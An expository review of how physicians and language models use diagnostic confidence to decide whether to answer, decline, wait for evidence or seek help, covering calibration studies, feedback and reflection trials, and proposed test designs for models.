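Researchers often record how sure physicians are and whether they would order a test, look something up, refer the patient or ask a colleague. Friedman and colleagues used the wish for help as their measure of confidence, which assumes that physicians seek help when they are unsure. The evidence for that assumption is mixed.

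### What physicians do when they are unsure

The clearest support comes from pathologists. *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?* (Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues, 2023) analysed two experiments in which 187 American pathologists diagnosed skin biopsies and 115 diagnosed breast biopsies. Each pathologist examined 48 or 60 cases, rated their confidence in every diagnosis from 1 to 6, and said whether they would normally want a second opinion. The skin group also said whether they would order special stains or other tests.

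The average AUROC2 was 0.64 for skin and 0.66 for breast, but individual pathologists ranged from 0.37 to 0.87. For skin pathologists with an AUROC2 of 0.8, the odds of wanting a second opinion were 4.6 times as high when the diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. For those at 0.5, whose confidence distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones no better than chance, the odds were only 1.2 times as high, which could easily be luck. The pattern was similar for breast pathologists (4.1 and 1.6 times).

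These pathologists seem to have asked for help when they felt unsure, which was useful only if they felt unsure about the cases they were likely to get wrong. Clayton and colleagues measured sensitivity, not calibration, although Aiyer and colleagues, apparently referring to this experiment, say that better-calibrated pathologists asked for more tests when unsure. The requests were also hypothetical, so nobody had to wait for a result or pay for one.

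In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, the 117 residents' requests for extra resources were much less informative. The residents were about 12 points more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, but they wanted extra resources for 59% of the right diagnoses and 68% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, the internists in the 2013 experiment mostly didn't ask for more tests or consultations on the harder cases.

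Hautz, Sauter and colleagues (2020), in *What determines diagnostic resource consumption in emergency medicine*, followed 473 real patients who were admitted to a medical ward from the emergency department of Bern's university hospital. After each admission, the physician rated how uncertain the diagnosis was and how difficult and unfamiliar the case was. The researchers combined the three ratings into one score and compared it with the cost of the physicians' work, laboratory tests and imaging. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about $128 more spending per patient, or 11% of the average. This was slightly more than the effect of the urgency of the patient's condition. The physicians' experience and workload had no measurable effect.

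Hautz and colleagues attribute the extra spending to physicians' confidence, but their data don't quite support that. When they entered the difficulty and uncertainty ratings separately, difficulty predicted spending and uncertainty didn't. The physicians also gave their ratings after the tests, so some cases may have seemed difficult because the tests hadn't settled them. And this analysis didn't check whether the extra tests went to the patients most likely to be misdiagnosed, so we can't tell if the money was well spent.

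Other results contradict each other. In the review by Aiyer and colleagues, American hospital physicians ordered more tests when they were less confident, but another study linked higher confidence to more referrals to specialists. Researchers have linked unnecessary medication to both overconfidence and underconfidence. These results may conflict because physicians can take the same action for opposite reasons. A physician may refer a patient because the diagnosis is unclear, or because it is clear and the patient needs a surgeon. Researchers should therefore also record the reason for an action.

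### When is it worth answering?

Whether an action suits a confidence rating depends on the costs. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer costs nothing. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average result of answering is

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

An answer gains points on average only when $p$, its chance of being right, is above 90%. At 95% the average gain is half a point, and at 80% the average loss is a full point.

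In a hospital, though, declining usually has a downside. If passing a case to a senior colleague loses one point, answering is better whenever $10p - 9$ is above −1, so the threshold falls to 80%. Someone who is 85% sure should then answer, although they should decline if declining loses no points. A tester therefore has to state the penalties before judging anyone's decisions.

With the penalties fixed, a calibration test becomes a test of behaviour. Suppose three models, C, D and E, diagnose the same 100 cases, each stating 95% confidence on 60 and 70% on the other 40. Declining to answer carries no penalty. Models C and D are perfectly calibrated, so they are right on 57 of the 60 and 28 of the 40. Model E is right on only 51 of the 60.

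| Model | What it does | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (well calibrated) | Answers only the sixty | 57 | 3 | +30 |
| D (well calibrated) | Answers all hundred | 85 | 15 | −50 |
| E (overconfident) | Answers only the sixty | 51 | 9 | −30 |

C and D score the same on every measure of confidence, but D does far worse because low confidence doesn't change what it does. E always follows the rule but still does worse than a model that declines every case.

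### Do models decline because they are unsure?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to decline a question. They used four models that are now fairly old, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and a thousand factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases.

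In the first phase, the models had to answer each question. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, which they had calibrated on another thousand questions, and also asked the models to state it in words. In the second phase, they asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option to decline, and told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. Because they had measured confidence before declining was possible, the decision to decline couldn't have influenced the measurement.

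GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. A 10-point rise in its confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted GPT-4o's decisions about ten times as strongly as did the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant material.

Declining questions didn't improve GPT-4o's accuracy much, however. It got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer and 69% of those it chose to answer. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC2 of 0.90 on the calibration questions. If it had answered the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest token probabilities, it would probably have got about 90% or more of them right. Confidence clearly influenced its decisions to answer or decline, but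 those decisions didn't use most of the useful information in it.

A correlation like this doesn't prove that confidence causes a model to decline, so in the third phase the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They averaged that activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28% of them without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

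This effect is very large, but the researchers may not have changed confidence alone. They chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability of *declining*. The pattern they added must therefore have contained some of the tendency to decline, and adding that would change how often Gemma declined regardless of its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues took the pattern from the second phase because steering tends to work best with patterns from the same setting. It would be cleaner to take the pattern from the first phase, when the models couldn't decline, and check whether the effect remained.

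In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline to answer when their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. By the same fitted formula, a threshold of 90% would make it decline more than half the time even when it was completely confident. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it decline most often at the 100% threshold. This kind of test can therefore measure how well a model follows a particular prompt as much as how it uses its confidence.

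Other models have the opposite fault. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer instead of giving them a confidence threshold. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they mostly did not use it and kept answering when the penalty was high. They lost much more than they would have by following their own ratings. This may be partly because these models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues supplied it.

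How often a model declines is also a poor guide to whether it declines the right questions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared decisions to decline with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier phase. GPT-4o declined 85% of the questions it had got wrong and 65% of those it had got right. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, declined 17% and 14%. Gemma 4 declined the two groups at nearly the same rate, which is a more serious problem than how rarely it declined.

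### When one mistake is more dangerous

A physician who is unsure whether a headache is urgent should lean towards "urgent", because missing a dangerous headache is worse than treating a harmless one as urgent. In signal detection theory, this means moving the cutoff between "urgent" and "not urgent" without any change in skill.

Servajean and Servajean tested whether models do this without being given a threshold. They gave the same three models their three sentence tasks again, without asking for confidence. Some prompts said that one of the two answers was high-risk, some said so of the other answer, and some didn't mention risk. They measured the cutoff as

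$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

which is 0 when a model leans towards neither answer. The table gives the distance that the cutoff moved between the two warnings.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Speech or writing | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Missing "the" | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

All three models became more reluctant to give the answer described as risky, but GPT-5 moved its cutoff roughly three to nine times as far as the others. One warning for Mistral on speech or writing and one for DeepSeek on missing words had no detectable effect.

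For example, if GPT-5 was as skilled at the tone task as in the earlier experiment, then without a warning it would give one answer on about 3% of the sentences where the other was right. A warning about that answer would cut this to about 0.5%, but GPT-5 would then miss about 25% of the sentences where that answer was correct, up from 9%.

GPT-5 must have switched to the safe answer mostly on sentences where the evidence was weak. Switching on randomly chosen sentences would have lowered its d' from about 3.2 to 2.6, but its d' on this task didn't clearly change. This is good indirect evidence that GPT-5 used something like its own uncertainty, even though nobody asked it for a confidence rating.

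The experiment can't show whether GPT-5 moved its cutoff by the right amount, because "high risk" isn't a number. If both kinds of sentence are equally common and one error is nine times as bad as the other, the best cutoff is $\ln(9)/d'$, or about 0.68 at GPT-5's skill. Its actual cutoff was 0.93, which would be best if one error were about 20 times as bad. A tester who stated how many times worse one error was could compare a model's cutoff with the best one. The headache vignettes would work well for this, since physicians could take the same test.

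### When to stop collecting evidence

A physician can also wait and find out more. In September 2026, Feng, Lu and colleagues tested whether models know when they have enough evidence for a diagnosis (*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*). They divided 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings each and revealed the findings one at a time. After each finding, a model could wait for the next one or pick one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case.

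The researchers also marked the point in each case where the findings first ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. Three other language models had to agree on this point, and people checked only some of the results. The table shows how seven open models did with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Answered before that point, off → on | Right when it answered, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% → 99.7% | 10.9% → 11.3% |
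| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% → 99.7% | 30.5% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 99.6% | 59.2% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% → 99.6% | 55.4% → 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% → 94.9% | 70.2% → 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% → 94.1% | 72.9% → 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% → 97.3% | 70.5% → 28.5% |

An early answer isn't always a mistake, because the nine-to-one rule favours answering at 95% confidence even if another diagnosis is still possible. But these models' accuracy was far below 95%, and reasoning made nearly all of them much worse. When the researchers blocked answers before the marked point, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 points, depending on the model.

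With reasoning on, the models seem to have answered early because their confidence was inaccurate, rather than because they ignored accurate confidence. The six Qwen models had calibration errors of 74 to 90 points, which means they were nearly certain of diagnoses that were mostly wrong. However, Feng and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities, which step-by-step reasoning tends to inflate. Asking the models how sure they were might have produced lower numbers.

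Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem. It answered early in only 11% of cases but never answered at all in 60%. When it did answer, it was right about 85% of the time. Feng and colleagues then built a system that showed the model all the findings again at each step, and at most its last two decisions. The system also supplied notes on easily confused diseases and used a separate call to the model to review each diagnosis. With this help, Opus got 85% of all cases right. Even without the notes and the review, it got 75% of a 200-case sample right. It evidently had most of the medical knowledge it needed, and a long record of its own decisions to wait may have led it to keep waiting.

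The study also counts answering *after* the marked point as a fault. This is harder to accept because waiting carried no penalty and the next finding always arrived, so the best policy was to see every finding before answering. A small penalty for each extra finding would make the test more like medicine, where tests cost money and delay can harm the patient.

Models also gave some findings the wrong weight. Reordering the same early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, partly because a model that answered early had seen different findings in each version. But outcomes also often differed when the model had seen the same findings in both versions before answering, even though its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were then almost identical. The probabilities alone therefore don't explain when a model commits to a diagnosis. In another experiment, a strongly misleading finding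 lowered accuracy by up to 27 points compared with a weakly misleading one. Because the findings came in a fixed sequence, these experiments don't test whether a model would ask for the most useful finding.

### Scoring ratings and actions separately

A single score for safe behaviour would hide the differences between these failures. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* shows how to separate them in physicians. After rating their confidence in each diagnosis, participants chose whether to do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat. The researchers then calculated two correlations for each person, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation.

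| | Confidence and being right | Confidence and the choice to act or do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Residents | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Medical students | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Residents and dermatologists didn't differ reliably in accuracy or in the first correlation, but the dermatologists' decisions were much more closely correlated with their confidence. A test that collected only diagnoses and confidence ratings would not have shown this difference. The second correlation is a crude measure, though, because it counts treating a patient and consulting a colleague as the same kind of action, even though treatment suits a confident physician and consultation an unsure one. A better measure would compare seeking help (tests and consultations) with committing to a diagnosis (treating or doing nothing).

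For models, a tester can collect the ratings in one conversation and the decisions in another, so that being asked for a rating doesn't make the model more cautious. The tester can then compare the model's actual score with the score it would have had by following its own ratings. Model D scored −50 but would have scored +30, so it lost 80 points by ignoring its ratings. Model E scored −30 and would have scored the same by following its ratings, so its low score comes entirely from the ratings themselves.

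The two models also need different remedies. A hospital could fix D without retraining it, by accepting only answers given with more than 90% confidence. The same filter would do nothing for E until someone corrected its confidence ratings. E is right 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, so the correction would lower those ratings to 85% and the filter would then send all hundred cases to a physician.

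## Can feedback improve calibration?

A hospital could correct for Model E's overconfidence by reading its "95%" as 85%. Feedback is meant to help physicians or models correct their own confidence. Physicians rarely learn how their diagnoses turned out, so medical researchers have given them this information in experiments and then checked whether their calibration improved.

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) tested whether feedback improved calibration in diagnosing chest X-rays. They recruited 125 medical interns in the Netherlands and randomly assigned them to three groups; 116 finished the study. Each intern diagnosed 20 X-rays, choosing among a collapsed section of lung, fluid around the lung, air around the lung, a tumor, and no abnormality. The interns rated their confidence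 in each answer from 0 to 10.

After every answer, the interns saw the X-ray again. The first group got no further information. The second got performance feedback, which told them only whether they were right. The third got information feedback, which gave the correct diagnosis and explained how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. CT scans had confirmed the reference diagnoses.

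| Feedback | Right on the new X-rays | Average confidence | Gap if 10 means 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 out of 10 | +8 points |
| Performance | 65% | 6.4 out of 10 | −1 point |
| Information | 68% | 6.4 out of 10 | −4 points |

The interns without feedback were somewhat overconfident, and those who got feedback weren't, because they had become better at reading X-rays. Feedback raised accuracy by 16 to 19 points, and it also raised confidence, by about 6 points out of 100. If accuracy had stayed at 49%, the same rise in confidence would have increased the overconfidence from 8 points to about 15.

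Even feedback of only "right" or "wrong" could teach the interns this. There were only five possible diagnoses, and each came up four times, so an intern who learned that "tumor" was wrong had fewer options to consider when a similar picture appeared. This may be why the explanations added so little.

### Why R-squared can't settle it

Staal and colleagues measured calibration by plotting average confidence against average accuracy, apparently with one point per intern, and calculating R², the share of the variation in one that a straight line can predict from the other. R² was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with performance feedback and 0.19 with information feedback. They interpreted the higher values with feedback as better calibration.

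But R² is a squared correlation across interns, so it measures neither their overconfidence nor how well each intern could tell right answers from wrong ones. It also tends to rise when people differ more in skill, even if they judge themselves no more accurately. Feedback may have widened those differences, since some interns probably learned more than others from the 20 X-rays.

The rise from 0.05 to 0.19 is also weak evidence of any change. In groups of about 40 people, chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time.

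Staal and colleagues acknowledge that the interns may have become more accurate without getting better at estimating their confidence. Comparing each intern's confidence in right and wrong answers would have been more informative, though each intern gave only ten answers.

They also report that feedback improved R² on the easier X-rays but not on the difficult ones, where it was 0.02 or less in every group. But the test included only two difficult X-rays, so an intern's accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. That leaves little variation for confidence to predict, so the trial can't show whether feedback helps on hard cases.

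### When feedback didn't change accuracy

Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues came closer to testing confidence alone in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021). They gave 69 first-year general practice residents 12 written cases, each with a different condition, from scarlet fever to multiple sclerosis. After each case, about half the residents saw the correct diagnosis beside their own and had to compare the two.

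Accuracy was almost the same with feedback (43%) as without it (42%), because learning that one patient had scarlet fever doesn't help much to diagnose the next patient's back pain. Any difference in calibration therefore had to come from a difference in confidence.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right diagnoses (1 to 9) | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Confidence in wrong diagnoses (1 to 9) | 5.1 | 5.3 |
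| Difference | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The residents who got feedback were slightly less overconfident on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their confidence was lower mainly for correct diagnoses. Kuhn and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis after the main one, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the residents learned that they were often wrong but not which diagnoses to doubt. The feedback would then not help a hospital that used their confidence to choose which cases to recheck, and might make those choices slightly worse.

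But in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018), students and specialists who had seen the correct diagnoses for earlier cases were better calibrated on three new ones. According to Kuhn and colleagues, those cases were easy, and the participants may just have learned to give high ratings. Someone who has just got several easy cases right can rate the next three highly without judging each one, and will probably look well calibrated.

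Kuhn and colleagues also suggest that telling residents only the correct diagnosis doesn't teach them which signs in a case should have made them doubtful. That seems plausible, but the interns who got explanations with their X-rays gave the same average confidence rating as those who only learned whether they were right. The explanations covered how to recognise each disease, though, not when to be unsure.

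### Reflection instead of feedback

A physician can also look for reasons to doubt a diagnosis before learning the correct answer. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 skin images and rate their confidence. One group then listed the features that supported their diagnosis and those that contradicted it, named two alternatives, and listed the features for and against each. The other group looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

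The students who reflected got 50% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 38% for the others. But they were already 5.5 points ahead before reflecting, so reflection can account for only about half of the difference. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition rather than individual students, which made it more likely that the groups would differ from the start.

Average final confidence was 64% with reflection and 59% without it, and overconfidence was 15 points with reflection and 20 without. Both differences could be due to chance. As with the X-rays, any improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, since confidence was also higher in the group that reflected.

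Reflection didn't improve accuracy in a larger trial either. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports a trial in which 186 students diagnosed four vignettes from Friedman and colleagues' collection. The students were randomly assigned to give only a first impression, or to reflect and name two or six alternatives. Final accuracy was 47% for first impressions, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six. Average confidence hardly changed during reflection.

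Naming alternatives got the right diagnosis onto the students' lists in about 70% of cases, but the students often didn't choose it. They switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 40 times, and from a wrong one to a right one only 30 times.

Lambe and colleagues had suspected that asking for six alternatives might make students *more* confident, because a student who struggles to think of a sixth may conclude that there aren't many good ones. They found no sign of this, but students in that group named only three alternatives on average, so the study didn't test the idea well.

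*Metacognitive scaffolds improve self-judgments of accuracy in a medical intelligent tutoring system* (2014) reports a more favourable result. Its 31 pathology and dermatology residents diagnosed tissue slides with a computer tutor. After two hours of immediate feedback, they moved on to one of two aids, one of which had them consider alternatives. But the trial was small, and it had no comparison group without an aid.

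### Correcting a model in a conversation

A language model can receive feedback in two ways. A user can tell it that its last answer was wrong, but the effect normally ends with the conversation. A developer can also train the model on judgments of its answers, which affects every later conversation.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) studied feedback within a conversation. The study gave six open models a series of word pairs. For some pairs, the user supplied both words, and for others the model supplied the second. Later in the conversation, the model had to identify who had supplied each second word and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the 4,800 conversations, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct.

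Without feedback, the models tended to attribute words to the user. They correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. With feedback, they correctly identified 57% of each. Feedback reduced this bias but did not improve average accuracy, which stayed at about 57%.

The models' confidence fell with feedback but didn't become a better guide to which answers were right. On a six-point scale, their ratings averaged 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Both differences are tiny, so the ratings were practically useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with or without feedback.

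Individual models reacted differently to feedback. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3 70B got better at the task with feedback (its d' rose from 2.0 to 2.3), but its AUROC2 was only 0.34, so it tended to be less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The low AUROC2 came from combining the two kinds of word. Combining them can push a model's AUROC2 below 0.50 if the model is less confident on the kind of question it answers better. When Ranjan and colleagues looked only at words from the user, Llama's confidence was more informative with feedback. Gemma 3 12B tended to give the opposite of the right answer after feedback.

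The models were small or somewhat dated, and remembering who supplied a word is very different from diagnosing a patient. Feedback also made the conversations longer and more cluttered, and the experiment had no condition with meaningless verdicts, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the verdicts themselves.

### Training a model on its own results

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave the correct option and treated this as its accuracy. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that number from the question, minimizing the squared error. The copy no longer answered questions, and the original's answers stayed fixed, so training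 couldn't close the gap between predicted and actual accuracy by raising accuracy. The test questions came from topics left out of training.

Before training, the models' estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every set of questions. Some of this very large gain may come from a change in method. The untrained models wrote their estimates as text, while the researchers read the trained models' estimates from a probe, a small added component that converts internal activity into a number.

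What the models learned depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions. Yax and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy and with answer consistency, which they calculated from how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one option. Suppose a model assigns a 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88 out of 1.

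The difference is clear in one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B. On arithmetic test questions, which were very similar to the training ones, its confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical test questions, which came from different specialties than the training ones, its confidence correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

The model was therefore too confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many of these questions was close to zero. Other models behaved similarly, and the confidence of those trained on arithmetic also followed how consistently they answered science or medical questions.

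Yax and colleagues suggest that the models combine two sources of information. The first is how strongly the model favors an answer, which is available for any question. The second is a record of how well it did on similar questions, which exists only for topics close to its training. When a model strongly favors a wrong answer, only the record can reveal the error. A hospital that wanted to train a model's confidence would therefore need to use cases very similar to its own, and shouldn't expect the training to expose such errors in other specialties.

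A model can also learn to *state* better confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a small Llama model answer factual questions and write a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. Its reward in training was $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the average reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2 = q^2-(p-q)^2$$

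The first term is larger when the answer is more likely to be right. The second is the Brier score's penalty for misstating the true chance that the answer is right. A model trained only to lower its Brier score could score perfectly by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. The first term removes that incentive, because under this reward such answers earn nothing, while a right answer with full confidence earns one point.

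| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| Bias | +52 points | +5 points |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

Unlike in the X-ray trial, the gap closed because confidence fell. Training also did more than lower every rating. A model that gave 35.8% confidence to every answer would have no bias but a Brier score of 0.230, clearly worse than 0.166. Some of the improvement may come from recognising which of the five sets a question belonged to, since the model was far more accurate on some sets than others. But within each set, its average confidence was 16 to 36 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with about 9 points overall before training.

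Guo and colleagues also report that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The starting value of 0.383 is inconsistent with the other figures, because ECE is never smaller than the bias, which was 0.52. They may have marked the answers differently for that calculation.

On 500 of the questions, simpler methods left more wrong answers above 50% confidence than reward training did. The share was 3% after reward training, 69% after rescaling the untrained model's confidence with one formula, and 7% after training the model to copy target confidence numbers. The untrained model's accuracy was 24.5%, which rose to 27.4% with reward training but fell to 21.1% with training on target numbers.

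These are good results for a small model, but all the questions were similar factual ones. Guo and colleagues didn't test the trained model on a subject far from those questions. The findings of Yax and colleagues suggest that the model would remain highly confident in its firmly held errors there.

### A feedback trial for models

A version of the X-ray trial for models could distinguish improvements in self-assessment from improvements in diagnosis. The tester would first have the model diagnose each case in a new conversation and store the answers. For feedback, the tester would write twenty of these cases and their stored answers into a single conversation, then randomly assign copies of it to different arms. Most arms would contain the same cases and answers and differ only in what follows each answer.

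| Arm | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| No feedback | The 20 cases and its answers |
| Sham feedback | The same, with "right" or "wrong" assigned at random |
| Performance feedback | The same, with the true verdicts |
| Information feedback | The same, with the correct diagnoses and the reasons for them |
| Study material | The 20 cases with correct diagnoses and reasons, but without its answers |

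Shuffling the true verdicts among the cases is the best way to produce feedback for the sham arm. A model that got 12 of the 20 cases right would still read "right" 12 times, but on average only about half of the verdicts would be true. Tossing a coin for each verdict would instead mark only about half of its answers right, which alone might lower its confidence.

The tester would then show the model a new case with the model's stored answer, presented as its own, and ask for the probability that the answer is right. Because the model gave all these answers before any feedback, accuracy is identical in every arm, and AUROC2 needs no correction for skill. Each test case should go into a separate copy of the conversation so that one rating can't influence the next.

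Suppose 60% of the stored answers are right. The table gives one possible set of results.

| Arm | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 85% | 75% | 81% | +21 points |
| Sham feedback | 65% | 55% | 61% | +1 point |
| Performance feedback | 75% | 40% | 61% | +1 point |

The sham feedback would look as effective as the true verdicts if we measured only bias, but the model in that arm has only learned how often it is wrong. With the true verdicts, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grows from 10 points to 35, so the model has also become better at telling which answers to doubt. If the two arms had the same results, the true verdicts would only have lowered the model's confidence in all its answers, much as feedback may have done to the residents in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment.

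The model's medical knowledge can change even when its answers are held constant. After reading an explanation of how to recognise a collapsed lung, the model might identify one of its stored answers as wrong. Its confidence in that answer should then fall, but the drop would reflect better medical knowledge rather than better self-assessment. The study-material arm would show how much of the improvement comes from medical knowledge alone.

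The test should also include cases that are near to and far from the feedback in subject. The feedback could cover chest diseases in half of the conversations and skin diseases in the other half, while the model rates the same chest and skin answers in both. Every test case would then be near the feedback in one half and far from it in the other, so a difference in difficulty between the two specialties couldn't distort the comparison.

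To study repeated errors separately, the tester could run each test case ten times before the trial and flag those where the model gave the same wrong diagnosis at least nine times. If in-conversation feedback works like the training in Yax and colleagues' experiment, the model's confidence in these errors will fall on cases close to those used for feedback but stay high on distant ones.

With 300 test cases, 180 of them answered correctly, an AUROC2 of 0.70 would be uncertain by about ±0.06. Comparisons between arms would be somewhat more precise, because all arms rate the same answers. The tester should also repeat the trial with several dozen sets of 20 feedback cases, since any one set might be unusually instructive. Unlike an intern, who can't join the control group after seeing the explanations, the model starts each conversation afresh, so the tester can use every set in every arm.

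A hospital would also want to know how the model performs on new patients after feedback. The tester can have the model diagnose the test cases again in each arm and score those answers separately. If accuracy rises on the new answers but the model's confidence in its stored answers becomes no more informative, the feedback has improved its medical knowledge but not its ability to judge its own answers.

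To study training instead, the tester would need thousands of stored answers and would train a separate copy of the model for each arm. The verdicts should be about the original model's answers, as in Yax and colleagues' experiment, and the confidence question should be the same before and after training. Two sham arms would be useful, one trained on verdicts shuffled across all cases and the other on verdicts shuffled within each specialty. The first copy can learn only how often the model is right overall. The second can also learn that the model is worse at skin diseases than at chest diseases, but not which of its skin diagnoses are wrong. If true verdicts give no higher AUROC2 than verdicts shuffled within specialties, the training has taught the model which specialties it is weak in, but not which of its answers within them are wrong.

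Physicians could take part in a similar trial. In one session, they would diagnose the test cases and rate their confidence. In a second, they would get feedback on other cases and then rate their confidence in their earlier diagnoses again. Some would remember their first ratings, so the sessions should be several weeks apart. Sham verdicts would be harder to justify, because a physician told that a correct diagnosis was wrong might treat a real patient differently before the researchers reveal the truth.

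## How does a model differ from a physician as a test subject?

If 125 copies of one model replaced the 125 interns in a feedback trial, the trial would have one participant, measured 125 times. The copies may give different answers, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, but they have the same training and the same misconceptions.

Many answers from one model can provide less evidence than the same number from different physicians. In the headache experiment, 52 physicians each judged 60 vignettes, making 3,120 decisions in total. A tester could collect as many answers by running one model 52 times on the same vignettes. If 75% were right, treating them all as independent would give a margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points on the model's accuracy.

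The true margin is much wider, because the second answer to a vignette adds little to the first. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the values that models express, gives the standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of answers by

$$1+\rho(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers per vignette, and $\rho$ is how alike those answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If $\rho$ is 0.8, the divisor is 41.8, so the 3,120 answers are equivalent to about 75 independent ones and the margin is ±10 points. A single run of the 60 vignettes would have given ±11 points, so the other 51 runs narrow the margin by only about one point.

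The mistake of counting texts from the same prompt separately is easy to miss because it shrinks the margin of error without changing the average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts each prompt once, together with its paraphrases and every text generated from it. In one of its measurements, counting the texts separately would have made the sample look more than a hundred times larger.

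Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends choosing the unit to fit the claim. For tests of confidence, that gives:

| Claim | What the tester needs many of |
|---|---|
| How well this model judges such cases | Cases |
| How much this model's answers vary | Runs |
| How well physicians judge such cases | Physicians and cases |
| How well models judge such cases | Separately developed models and cases |

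Physician experiments often use too few cases. The 2013 experiment had 118 internists but only two hard vignettes, and recruiting many more internists would not have made up for the lack of hard cases.

### Twenty models are not twenty physicians

Claims about models in general require testing many models, and few experiments test enough. According to *GYROval*, ordinary significance tests become unreliable with fewer than about 50 independent groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Lin advises treating results from a handful of models as descriptions of those models only. The population the models would represent is also unclear, since developers replace them every few months.

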